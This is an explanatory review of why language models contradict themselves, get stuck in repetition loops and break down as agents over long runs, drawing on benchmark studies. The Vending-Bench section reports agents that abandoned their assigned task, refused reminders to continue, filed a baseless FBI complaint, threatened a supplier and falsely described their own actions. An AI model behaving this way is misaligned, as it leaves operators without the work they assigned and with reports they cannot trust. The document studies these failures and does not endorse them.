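More self-contradictions can be a sign of better writing. GPT-2 Small had one of the lowest rates of self-contradiction in the Scarecrow data. Dou and colleagues explain that its text was so incoherent and off-topic that it seldom made a clear statement for a later one to contradict. In one of their examples, a reader marked GPT-2 Small's entire paragraph as off the prompt or incoherent, while GPT-3's paragraph was readable and contained two serious contradictions.

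Readers also overlook self-contradictions. A single reader marked only 9% of the tokens that the other nine, taken together, had marked as self-contradictory. Contradictions are therefore hard to measure in long texts, where the conflicting statements may be pages apart.

### Where long stories stand now

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models to write stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words from 2,000 prompts. They then had o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, search each story for contradictions and quote both conflicting passages. It reported 0.113 contradictions per 10,000 words in GPT-5's stories, or about one for every eleven stories. The rate was 0.305 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.520 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.447 for the open-weight model MiniMax-M1. Mistakes about facts and timelines were the most common.

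When models contradict themselves now, the conflicting passages tend to be far apart. Contradictions about geography appeared, on average, 31% of the story's length after the original statement, or about 2,800 words later in a 9,000-word story. GPT-2 could contradict itself within one sentence, and its context window was too short to include text from 2,800 words earlier.

Size alone does not explain the ranking. Qwen3-32B had a contradiction rate of 0.537, and a reasoning version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters had a rate of 0.559. The larger model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, so this isn't a clean test of size, but it gives no sign that the extra parameters reduced contradictions.

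The absolute numbers are less reliable than the comparisons. To test the judge, Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories. The judge found 55% of them, while two professional web novelists found 17%. Natural contradictions may be subtler than planted ones, in which case the judge misses a larger share of them.

Results are very different with a different judge. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge stories from the same benchmark. They reported about 8 contradictions per 10,000 words for GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model than GPT-5, when it wrote a story of that length in one go. Part of the gap comes from different counting methods. The original benchmark's code counts how many of 19 types of contradiction occur in a story, so three wrong dates count once, whereas Wan and Chen's figure of 8 counts each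 one. They still got 5.4 when they counted by type.

Both judges have scored stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In *ConWriter*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept o4-mini as the judge and found 1.3 errors per 10,000 words in five stories of about 12,000 words each, written from open-ended prompts. Wan and Chen, counting by type on 100 such prompts, found 6.2 per 10,000 words in slightly shorter stories. Five stories are very few, but the judge probably accounts for much of the difference. For GPT-5, the *ConWriter* figures work out to five reported errors in 20 stories of about 12,500 words each.

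*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) provides a human baseline for counts of plot holes in short stories. Models from 2024 retold classic tales in a modern setting, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the results for plot holes. It reported them in 14% of the originals, 27% of the retellings by Claude 3.5 Haiku and 53% of those by GPT-4o-mini. For summaries of fairy tales, the lowest rate for any model was 45%, compared with 31% for the full originals. One summary left out the dragon's brothers waking it from a year-long sleep, so the dragon chases the prince when it should still be asleep.

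Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second pass to check its findings, was correct about 74% of the time on a test with known answers, so some of the plot holes it reported were false alarms. For stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, most models did little better than guessing. The comparison with human originals is still useful because the same model checked both, but retelling or summarizing a story is a different task from writing a new one.

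### Whether contradictions accumulate with length

Li and colleagues found that the number of contradictions rose roughly in line with story length, so the rate per page was roughly steady. If each mistake made the next more likely, the rate should be higher in long stories. But a judge overlooks more contradictions when it reads a very long story. Wan and Chen saw the reported rate fall by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by about the same again between 50,000 and 100,000, although the writing had not improved. They therefore had the judge check roughly the last 10,000 words against everything before and report only the contradictions that surfaced there.

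The table gives the number of contradictions per 10,000 words for two ways of writing a story chapter by chapter. In the first, the model rewrites a plot summary after each chapter. In the second, it keeps a structured record of characters, past events and unresolved plot threads, and can look up earlier chapters.

| Model and method | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
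| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, record | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |

With the record, the rate of contradictions was hardly higher at 100,000 words than at 10,000. With the summary it rose, mostly between 10,000 and 20,000 words. Details missing from the summary explain that rise more simply than earlier mistakes causing later ones. The rise is poor evidence for the second explanation, because a model that works from a summary doesn't have the text of its earlier chapters. Even at a steady rate of 7 per 10,000 words, a 100,000-word novel would contain about 70 contradictions, few of which a casual reader would notice.

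The record also helped the model keep the thread of a story. When Wan and Chen removed it, contradictions in DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 20,000-word stories rose from 8.4 to 9.4 per 10,000 words, and the model left plot threads unresolved more often. *ConWriter* combines a similar memory with a check of each scene, and it cut the same model's reported contradiction rate at 12,000 words from 0.66 to 0.33. Neither method retrains the model, so part of the remaining problem is keeping the relevant facts available to it.

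Sampling may still contribute to contradictions. Li and colleagues measured *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, and found that in two Qwen3 models it was 12% and 19% higher in contradictory passages than in the stories as a whole. Where entropy is high, sampling has more chances to pick a wrong word, as it did when GPT-3 wrote that the armless Sally waved. But names, dates and quantities are hard to predict even in a flawless story, and they are also the details a story can get wrong, so the correlation alone doesn't show that less random sampling would help.

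### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these studies varies model size, later training and decoding together on the same long texts. A suitable experiment would take one family of open models in four sizes, each in a base version and an instruction-trained version. All eight models would write from the same prompts under four decoding rules: greedy decoding, greedy decoding with a frequency penalty, nucleus sampling and pure sampling. Human stories would be included as a baseline, and readers would mark each of the four failures separately without knowing the source of any text.

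The cost is manageable for short texts. Dou and colleagues found that 50 paragraphs per setting gave fairly stable counts, and they paid ten readers $3.50 each per paragraph. At that rate, 32 combinations would cost about $56,000. Stories of several thousand words would cost far more, and both readers and AI judges would miss many contradictions. To estimate how many they missed, the researchers would have to plant known errors in some stories.

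Each explanation predicts a different pattern. If decoding caused a fault, a better decoding rule should remove it from small models as well as large ones. If the model's weakness caused it, the fault should shrink as models get larger, whichever decoding rule is used. If later training removed it, versions of the same model from before and after that training should differ more than models of neighboring sizes do.

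To test the role of next-word prediction, each model would also continue a story from two starting points, 1,500 words by a human writer and 1,500 words of its own, and readers would mark faults only in the 500 words that follow. If the faults come from a model continuing from its own output, there should be clearly fewer of them when it continues the human text. If a small model contradicts the human writer's story as often as its own, its earlier mistakes are not causing the contradictions.

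## Why some current models still get stuck in loops

Of the failures seen in early language models, repetition loops are the one researchers have measured best in recent models, because a program can find them by comparing strings, while finding a contradiction takes a careful reader. Loops have become rare in the leading models but remain common in small ones, especially small *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering.

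### How often models loop now

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave nine open reasoning models 60 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They let each answer run up to 30,000 tokens, used no repetition penalty, and counted an answer as a loop if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

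*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) tested small models compressed to save memory by storing their numbers at lower precision. The tests covered prose and structured text, such as tables, logs and the data format JSON. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 models on long factual lists, such as every episode of a television series. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) included large commercial models, run at the companies' default settings.

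| Model | Task and setting | Share that looped |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Contest math, greedy decoding | 76% |
| The same family, 32 billion | Contest math, greedy decoding | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion | Contest math, greedy decoding | 30% |
| QwQ, 32 billion | Contest math, greedy decoding | 4% |
| Qwen3-4B, compressed | Structured text, recommended settings | 21% |
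| Qwen3-4B, compressed | Prose, recommended settings | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, compressed | Structured text, recommended settings | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, compressed | Prose, recommended settings | 7% |
| Gemma 4, four sizes | Lists known to cause loops, default settings | 18% |
| Gemma 4, four sizes | Two other lists, default settings | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 230 difficult exam questions, default settings | 0% |

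Each study defined a loop differently, so the rates are comparable only within a study. Chen and Wang generated text only with compressed models, so their rates don't show how much compression contributed to the looping.

Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the leading models of 2025, did not loop on any of the 230 questions, with reasoning mode on or off. A model that loops on 1% of such questions would still have about a one in ten chance of finishing all 230 without a loop. Everyday requests are mostly shorter and easier than these questions, so most users of a leading model will probably never see a loop.

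Both models did worse on LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks that Duan and colleagues designed to provoke loops. With reasoning on, each looped on about 5% of the tasks, almost always by repeating digits. But some of the outputs counted as loops may be correct answers. One published sample task asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The correct answer is 9,999 followed by a decimal point and 700 zeros, but the benchmark counts any repeating run of digits longer than 500 tokens as a loop. Repeated sentences are less ambiguous, and each model produced them on only two of the 700 tasks.

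### Repetition in the training text

One account of the cause starts with the training text. In 2021 Zihao Fu and colleagues argued that language itself contains words on which text converges, because many other words lead to them. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, summarizes their theory. They called this property of a word $w$ its *inflow*, the sum of its probabilities after every possible preceding word $v$:

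$$\text{inflow}(w)=\sum_{v}P(w\mid v)$$

Each time a model returns to the same word, it has another chance to repeat what followed that word before. Fu and colleagues reduced repetition by merging pairs of high-inflow words, meaning words that many different words are likely to lead to, into single vocabulary items.

In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) tested the simpler idea that models repeat themselves because their training text does. They sorted the passages in each of five text collections by how often they repeated a pair of words, cut each collection into six parts of equal length, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Under greedy decoding, models trained on the more repetitive parts repeated themselves more. But sorting text this way may also sort it by subject and style, so the correlation doesn't prove that repetition in the training text caused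 the difference.

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues left the text unchanged but hid repeated phrases from the model's *attention*, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens to predict the next one. They did this 60% of the time during training, so the model had to make its predictions without those phrases. As a control, they hid the same number of random tokens.

| Training on Wikipedia articles | Repeated word pairs in greedy output | Perplexity on human text |
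|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 21.98 |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.3% | 23.50 |
| Repeated phrases hidden | 9.8% | 28.26 |
| Human text | 3.6% | |

Hiding the repeats removed most of the repetition but made the model much worse at predicting human text, because earlier words help predict later ones. For example, an article about generals will mention generals again. When the researchers masked the earlier uses of words tied to an article's subject, an ordinary GPT-2 predicted those words noticeably less well.

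They also retested the inflow theory. Merging all high-inflow pairs lowered the share of repeated word pairs from 47% to 42%. Merging only the pairs that also repeated within a passage worked almost as well (44%), although it affected about a quarter as many words. Merging the same number of high-inflow pairs chosen at random didn't help (52%). Fu and colleagues' method therefore seems to have worked mostly by removing repeats.

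Neither larger models nor instruction training reliably removed repetition. In OPT, a family of open models, repetition under greedy decoding fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then leveled off. The 66-billion-parameter version still repeated itself a great deal, as Holtzman and colleagues had predicted. Li and colleagues trained Llama 2 separately on two sets of instructions with answers. Training on a set with little repetition cut the share of repeated word pairs in the model's output from 48% to 15%. Training on the other set, which was built from Wikipedia text and was about twice as repetitive, raised the share to 54%.

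### Copying circuits in the network

The other explanation is that loops come from the trained network, which contains parts that copy from the context. The best known are *induction heads*, parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current words and raise the probability of whatever came next. After "I love oranges. I love", such a head raises the probability of "oranges". This helps with names and quotations, but once the model has repeated itself, the heads copy that repetition.

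The two accounts overlap, because the network has to learn its copying circuits from text. Vera Zúñiga cites work from 2026 in which the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determined whether induction heads formed. Li and colleagues' experiment with hidden phrases also fits both accounts. They left the repeats in the text but stopped the network from using them, which showed that learning from repeats does the damage.

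If the training text alone determined whether a model gets stuck in loops, models trained on the same text should behave alike. Vera Zúñiga tested this in September 2026 on 17 models from many different developers. Zúñiga started each model from 96 pairs of random tokens, took the most probable next token, then gave the model only the latest two tokens and repeated the process. Some runs ended with a single token repeating indefinitely. Zúñiga called a model a "funnel" if at least 30% of its runs ended this way and at least 30% of all its runs reached the same token. Eight of the 17 models were funnels.

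The Pythia and GPT-Neo model families were trained on the same collection of text, but all four sizes of Pythia were funnels and none of the three sizes of GPT-Neo were. The larger GPT-Neo models often arrived at a line break, as Pythia did, but they then moved on to other tokens, while Pythia stayed on the line break. A version of Pythia trained on a copy of the text with most duplicate documents removed was still a funnel.

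So on this measure, the training text and the number of parameters do not determine the outcome. The comparison could not identify what does, because the families also differ in tokenizer, order of training data and training schedule. It also cannot overturn Li and colleagues' result, since they changed the training and observed the effect, whereas Vera Zúñiga compared finished models. The measure is also far removed from real writing, because the models could see only two tokens. When they could see 16, the self-repeating endpoints disappeared in four of the six models tested.

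Lazaridis and colleagues tried to remove loops by editing the network directly. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest Gemma 4 model got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41. The researchers searched for single neurons that contributed to such loops. Reversing the output of one neuron eliminated all 13 loops in the 128 answers they had used to choose that neuron.

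On new random seeds and reworded prompts, the same edit fixed five loops but caused three new ones, so the total fell only from six to four in 96 answers. Changing two neurons cut the number to one, but the model's lists became less complete. Across all four Gemma models, the chosen edits cut loops from 46 to 12 in 384 answers. The largest model needed changes to 1,062 neurons, and in another model, random edits of the same size worked about as well as the chosen ones. The rankings of suspect neurons also varied from one loop to the next. These results show that small changes to a network can suppress particular loops, but they don't point to a single loop circuit that developers could disable.

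When Lazaridis and colleagues let the two larger edited models write for longer, many of the remaining failures changed from repeating one phrase to endless self-correction about facts the models apparently hadn't learned. One model wrote "The Detail...no...I am looping" while trying to name a television episode.

### How a reasoning model enters a loop

Training for reasoning seems to have brought loops back. In the Qwen and Phi-4 families, Pipis and colleagues found that the ordinary chat models looped very little, while the reasoning models built on them looped a lot. A chain of thought contains restatements, second attempts and checks, so repeating earlier text is often useful.

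A model can loop more often than the teacher it learned from. OpenThinker3 learned from chains of thought written by QwQ-32B, but under greedy decoding the smallest OpenThinker3 looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. A perfect student would loop as often as its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues concluded that loops come largely from what the student failed to learn. The small model also looped on 51% of harder problems and 13% of easier ones.

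In one example, OpenThinker3 had to sort letter pairs and find a probability. It counted the pairings correctly, then kept restating that each word was a sorted pair, at first in varied wording and eventually in the same words. When the researchers gave QwQ-32B the text up to that point, it continued under greedy decoding without looping. In another example, the small model repeatedly made the same mistake about divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction and started over.

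Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task to study these two patterns separately. Each map has a start point and a junction with five paths leading from it, one of which ends at the goal. The model reads the map and writes a walk to the goal. In the training walks, each step goes toward the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3.

Going back to the start is easy to learn. Choosing the right path at the junction is hard, because the model has to trace each path to its end before taking the first step. A model that can't tell the $n$ paths apart does best in training by dividing the 0.7 equally among them:

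$$P(\text{each path})=\frac{0.7}{n},\qquad P(\text{back to start})=0.3$$

With five paths, each gets a probability of 0.14, so greedy decoding always returns to the start, even though the training walks went forward more than twice as often as they went back. This happens whenever the model can't distinguish between three or more paths.

The trained transformer behaved much as this calculation predicts. Under greedy decoding, it mostly went back and forth between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal only 5% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice of path. With shorter paths, which made the right one easier to learn, greedy decoding produced no loops. In a real chain of thought, the hard step would be coming up with a new idea, and the easy step would be restating something already established.

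They reproduced the repeated mistake with a different set of walks, which took a random path and returned to the start only after a dead end. Each path's ideal probability was 20%, and the model came close, with errors of around five percentage points. But if the model slightly favored a path on one visit to the junction, it usually favored the same path on the next, so greedy decoding kept choosing it and the model found the goal only 44% of the time. The model's second choice also tended to stay the same between visits. Greedy decoding never takes the second choice, so the model was not simply copying its past decisions.

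The researchers fixed this problem by changing the training walks to slightly favor paths not yet tried. A model trained on these walks never revisited a path under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

### How confidence builds once a loop has begun

*Circular Reasoning* traces what happens just before and after a loop begins, mainly in two open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Loops of repeated sentences usually began when the model could neither solve the problem nor stop. It then wrote more and more sentences starting with words like "Wait" or "But", and a growing share of its attention went to those words.

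The model began repeating ideas before it began repeating exact wording. Duan and colleagues represented each sentence by the network's internal numbers and sorted the sentences into 200 groups by similarity. The sentences were already cycling through the same few groups while their wording still varied. Checking for identical phrases would miss this stage.

Once the wording repeats, the probability of the next token rises toward 1. The two models' attention went mostly to the beginning of the text and roughly the last 128 tokens. In a loop, those recent tokens are all repeats, and the attention they receive keeps increasing. Researchers had already measured this self-reinforcement in models of GPT-2's size, and Chen and Wang found it again in eleven newer open models with up to 9 billion parameters.

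Pipis and colleagues showed that a very small amount of repetitive training data can make a model increasingly likely to repeat itself. They replaced one training walk in a thousand with a walk that went back and forth endlessly. The resulting model behaved normally at first, but each return to the start made another return more likely, until the probability was close to 1. Without those few walks, the probability stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that training text causes at least the rise in confidence, because a few web pages that repeat a line many times could have the same effect on a language model.

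Because the circling starts early, a program can sometimes predict the loop. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to give each sentence a score $x_i$ for how much the network's internal state resembled a loop, and added up the scores above a normal level $r$:

$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-r)$$

When $S_i$ stayed above a threshold for several sentences, the program raised an alarm. It predicted 64% to 76% of sentence loops, depending on the model, an average of 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before they began. It raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of answers that did not loop, which is too many for a system that would cut off the reasoning at every alarm.

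### Temperature and model size

Both studies found that higher temperatures reduce loops of repeated text. Pipis and colleagues saw fewer loops in larger models of the same family, while Duan and colleagues reported no significant link between model size and looping. This apparent disagreement mostly disappears when repeated sentences and repeated digits are counted separately. The table gives the LoopBench rates for two families of reasoning models, all run with a mild repetition penalty.

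| Model | Sentence loops, temperature 0.1 | Sentence loops, 0.6 | Sentence loops, 1.0 | Digit loops, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 61% | 45% | 4% | 17% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 14 billion | 45% | 37% | 2% | 19% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | 45% | 36% | 2% | 14% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 10% | 10% | 2% | 19% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 7% | 5% | 1% | 22% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 8% | 4% | 1% | 26% |

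In each family, sentence loops were rarer in the second-smallest model than in the smallest, and their frequency changed less with further increases in size. Digit loops became more common with size in the Qwen3 family. Larger models may be more likely to write out hundreds of digits when a task demands it, and some of the repeated digits are correct zeros. The difference between the families was larger than any effect of size. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters had far fewer sentence loops than an R1-Distill model with 32 billion, so training must matter a great deal.

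A higher temperature can stop the loops, but it doesn't correct the learning error. In the artificial task with the hard junction, Pipis and colleagues also trained a model on walks that sometimes explored wrong paths. At a temperature of 1, the model got out of its loops but took 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect student. When the errors were small, as in the task with equally good paths, the walks at a temperature of 1 were as short as they should be. On the contest problems, small models also stopped looping at higher temperatures but still wrote longer answers than their teacher.

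### Remedies and what they cost

Nucleus sampling can make a loop impossible to leave. With a threshold of 0.95, it discards every alternative as soon as the next token of the loop has a probability of at least 95%. If a loop has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 99%, pure sampling completes ten more rounds only 13% of the time, because there is a 1% chance of leaving the loop at each of the 200 tokens. Nucleus sampling completes all ten rounds every time. Chen and Wang call such a loop *locked*. They gave the eleven models passages repeated up to 200 times. With a threshold of 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages ended up locked, depending on the model, while none did under pure sampling.

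Removing the truncation doesn't solve the problem, however, because the model may still have only a small chance of leaving the loop and may reach the length limit first. At a temperature of 0.6, Qwen3-4B looped until the length limit in 59 of 360 structured texts with its recommended settings and in 53 without truncation.

A penalty has to keep up with the model's growing confidence. Suppose a rule subtracts a fixed amount $d$ from the score of the repeated token. If $q$ is the token's probability and $p$ the nucleus threshold, the token remains the only option whenever

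$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-d\;\ge\;\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $p=0.9$ and $d=3$, that happens once $q$ reaches 99.45%. After 200 repetitions, the typical token in a loop had a higher probability than that in all eleven models. A frequency penalty that counts tokens over the whole text eventually grows large enough, but some programs count only the last 64 tokens by default, which caps the penalty again.

Strong penalties on individual tokens visibly damage a model's output. With a repetition penalty of 1.3, one of the Gemma 4 models could no longer write working Rust code. The correct command, `writeln!`, was penalized because it had already appeared, so the model wrote the nonexistent `writable!` instead. Of 30 programs, 22 ran to the length limit in increasingly broken syntax.

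DRY (short for "Don't Repeat Yourself") penalizes a token only if it would continue a sequence that has already appeared. If the last $n$ tokens match an earlier passage, the token that came next in that passage loses

$$\lambda\,b^{\,n-a}$$

from its score. With the usual values ($\lambda=0.8$, $b=1.75$, $a=2$), a match of three tokens costs 1.4 and a match of ten costs about 70, which almost rules the token out. To protect formatting, matches can't extend across line breaks, colons, quotation marks or asterisks.

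Weidmann, Roush and colleagues tested the method, which Weidmann had invented, in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026). With it, the share of tokens that continued an earlier sequence of four or more tokens fell from 12.4% to 6.5% in three small models, and roughly halved in compressed models with 70 and 120 billion parameters. This measure also counts legitimate repetition, so a lower value isn't always an improvement.

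Chen and Wang found that DRY can fail to stop loops in structured text, because a colon or line break interrupts the match every few tokens and keeps the penalty small. When they inserted a colon after every six tokens of a repeated passage, 61% of the loops that had persisted under nucleus sampling also persisted under DRY. With a colon after every eight tokens, 0.2% did. They fixed this by adding a penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred. In 1,800 structured texts from five models, 319 looped to the length limit with the recommended settings, 150 with DRY, and none with DRY and the added penalty.

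The two studies got different results on whether DRY reduces math accuracy. Weidmann and colleagues found no measurable loss on school math problems with a model of 70 billion parameters. Chen and Wang measured losses of 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points on two sets of math problems, and attributed them to derivations constantly reusing the same expressions. The effect may depend on the model, so developers would need to measure it on their own. The new count-based penalty, used alone, preserved math accuracy, and just one of the 1,800 texts looped to the limit. But it still interfered with copying. In 160 attempts at a set of 16 copying tasks for each setting, one model succeeded 126 times with its recommended settings, 76 times with the count-based penalty and 29 times with DRY.

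Another remedy changes the *cache*, where programs store the numbers that attention has computed for earlier tokens so that they don't have to recompute them. When the cache is full, many programs keep the tokens that have received the most attention. In a loop those are the repeats, so the program discards the varied text that might have helped the model escape. In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead detect loops and delete the repeated text from the cache, keeping the start of the prompt, a sparse sample of older text and some recent tokens. They report that this cut the share of looping runs by more than 90 percentage points on tasks built to cause loops. However, the model loses access to much of the older text, which could matter in a long document whose details it needs later.

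### Cure or suppression

Evidence from small open models suggests that their tendency to loop is only suppressed. They loop less at higher temperatures but start again at low ones, and they often fail to finish an answer even when they don't loop. The clearest evidence comes from Lazaridis and colleagues, who used a Liquid AI method to train Qwen3.5-4B to prefer other tokens at the point where a loop would begin. On a test of 400 prompts, 181 answers contained repeated passages before the training and none did afterward. But the new answers to 113 of those 181 prompts still reached the length limit without finishing.

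Loops have become so rare in the leading models at default settings that suppression is probably not the only reason. The comparison of teachers and students suggests that better learning removes one cause of entering a loop, but that doesn't mean these models could get out of a loop once in one. Confidence in repeated text still rises in every open model that Chen and Wang tested. Nobody has published the same measurement for the leading commercial models, and their makers have mostly removed the temperature setting that outsiders would need to make it.

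The companies could settle this with two experiments on their own models. They could run hard problems under greedy decoding, with no repetition penalty or loop detector, and count the loops. They could also insert a sentence 5, 20 or 100 times into a model's unfinished chain of thought, record the probability of another copy, and see whether the model moves on and solves the problem. If a model rarely looped under greedy decoding and recovered from the inserted repetition, its developers would have fixed the fault. If it looped often or failed to recover, the default settings would only be hiding the fault.

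## How AI agents break down over long runs, and whether this is fading

An agent that loses track of its task can do more damage than a chatbot stuck in a loop, which wastes only one answer. A program keeps prompting the agent for its next action, so it may go on sending emails and spending money long afterward. John Schulman had speculated that language models couldn't work as digital employees because they lacked long-term coherence. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) measures this coherence by giving agents a job in which every step is easy but the steps go on for months. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, which puts AI models in charge of small businesses, some simulated and some real.

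### A vending machine as a test of coherence

In the simulation, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It finds wholesalers through a search engine, orders from them by email and sets prices. A second AI agent stocks the machine and collects the cash on written instructions from the first. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the season, the weather and the day of the week. Each action moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours.

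The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes and look them up later. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs use about 25 million tokens. Nearly all of these must be recent history that the model rereads at every step, since 1,000 turns at 30,000 tokens each would come to 30 million.

Backlund and Petersson ran each of nine models five times. They also had one person with no prior knowledge of the task do it for five hours. The score was the value of the cash and unsold goods at the end.

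| | Average score | Worst run | Average days until sales stopped | Share of the run by then | Average days until memory was full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 82% | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 80% | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 | 100% | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 44% | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 73% | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 42% | 9 |
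| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 13% | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 56% | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50% | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 16% | 111 |

On average, every model stopped selling before its run ended, while the person was still selling at the end. Results also varied greatly between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score was more than twice the person's. In its best run, it kept track of stock, average daily sales and bestsellers, and worked out that it sold more at weekends. But it made money in only three of its five runs, and in one of the other two it sold nothing.

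### From a late delivery to the FBI

The run without sales lasted about 18 simulated days. Wholesalers' confirmation emails give an expected arrival date, but the agent assumed the goods were in storage before they had arrived. It told its assistant to fill the machine, and the assistant reported an error. The agent would have solved the problem by checking the inventory again later.

The agent instead treated the error as a system failure. It had also misread the rules and acted as if ten days without a sale would end the business, when only ten days of unpaid fees would. It searched for a nonexistent support team, sent an urgent appeal to imaginary executives, and then gave notice that the business was closing.

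The simulation went on charging $2 a day. That would be wrong if the business had closed, and the agent reported it to the FBI as an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". When an automatic message told it to continue its mission, it refused, saying that the business was dead and that this was now a police matter. It answered further reminders with a made-up entry in a federal crime database, and then with a notice that the laws of physics ruled out the existence of the business. The agent had stopped working by message 391. The reminders continued until message 1,075, and the agent's reply, the last message of the run, was blank.

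This is a *meltdown*, in which an agent goes from sensible but mistaken work to looping, contradicting itself or inventing results. Each step up to the letter to the FBI makes some sense given the one before, but the agent never went back to check whether the goods had arrived.

Most of the failures in other runs had the same trigger, though they looked very different. In its worst run, o3-mini wrote that it would now use the tool for moving to the next day but did not call it, and repeated this in nearly the same words for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money. In another of its runs, Sonnet blamed poor sales on the location and began looking into permits for a new one, when in fact it had not stocked the machine properly. The loops, contradictions and drift found in GPT-2's paragraphs all reappear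 in the behavior of these agents.

Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the inventory only once, before the goods arrived, and then accused the supplier of keeping its money. It emailed the supplier every day threatening legal action, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

Recovery was rare but possible. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. It then began to narrate its situation as a story, in which the agent reread an old delivery email and noticed the date. Gemini then had the machine filled and made some sales.

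### Whether a full memory was to blame

Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day each model's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped. Limited memory was an obvious possible cause because language models often do worse with longer inputs, and once the 30,000 tokens are full, every new message pushes an old one out.

That number is less informative than it looks because it depends on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling after 25 days, although its memory did not fill until day 111. Without it, the correlation among the other eight models is 0.81. Even a high correlation would not show that full memory caused the models to stop selling, because a model that lets more days pass per message will both fill its memory and stop selling on a later date, even if the two are unrelated.

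The timing is better evidence that long inputs were not the whole problem. If they were, the models should have gotten worse while the input was growing and then held steady. But Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its memory was full, and o3-mini's stopped 34 days after. All the models could also accept at least 100,000 tokens, more than three times what the test gave them.

They may still have failed because older information had dropped out, which would fit the seven models whose sales stopped after the memory filled. But when Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini a memory of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens, the agents with more memory did worse. That is the opposite of what we would expect if forgetting were the cause, though five runs per setting with one small model are too few to settle the question. The result is also compatible with self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to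 make more errors when its earlier errors are still in the context.

Financial pressure did not cause the breakdowns either. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and tended to get stuck waiting for the next day.

### A harder test and much better results

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, keeps the machine, the $500 and the $2 fee, but a run lasts a simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt. Some suppliers now try to cheat the agent, and it has to negotiate lower prices with the honest ones. Deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. Agents also have better tools for notes and reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the final bank balance.

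Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The table compares this estimate with each model's average over five or six runs, taken from the leaderboard and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average balance after a year | Share of $63,000 |
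|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
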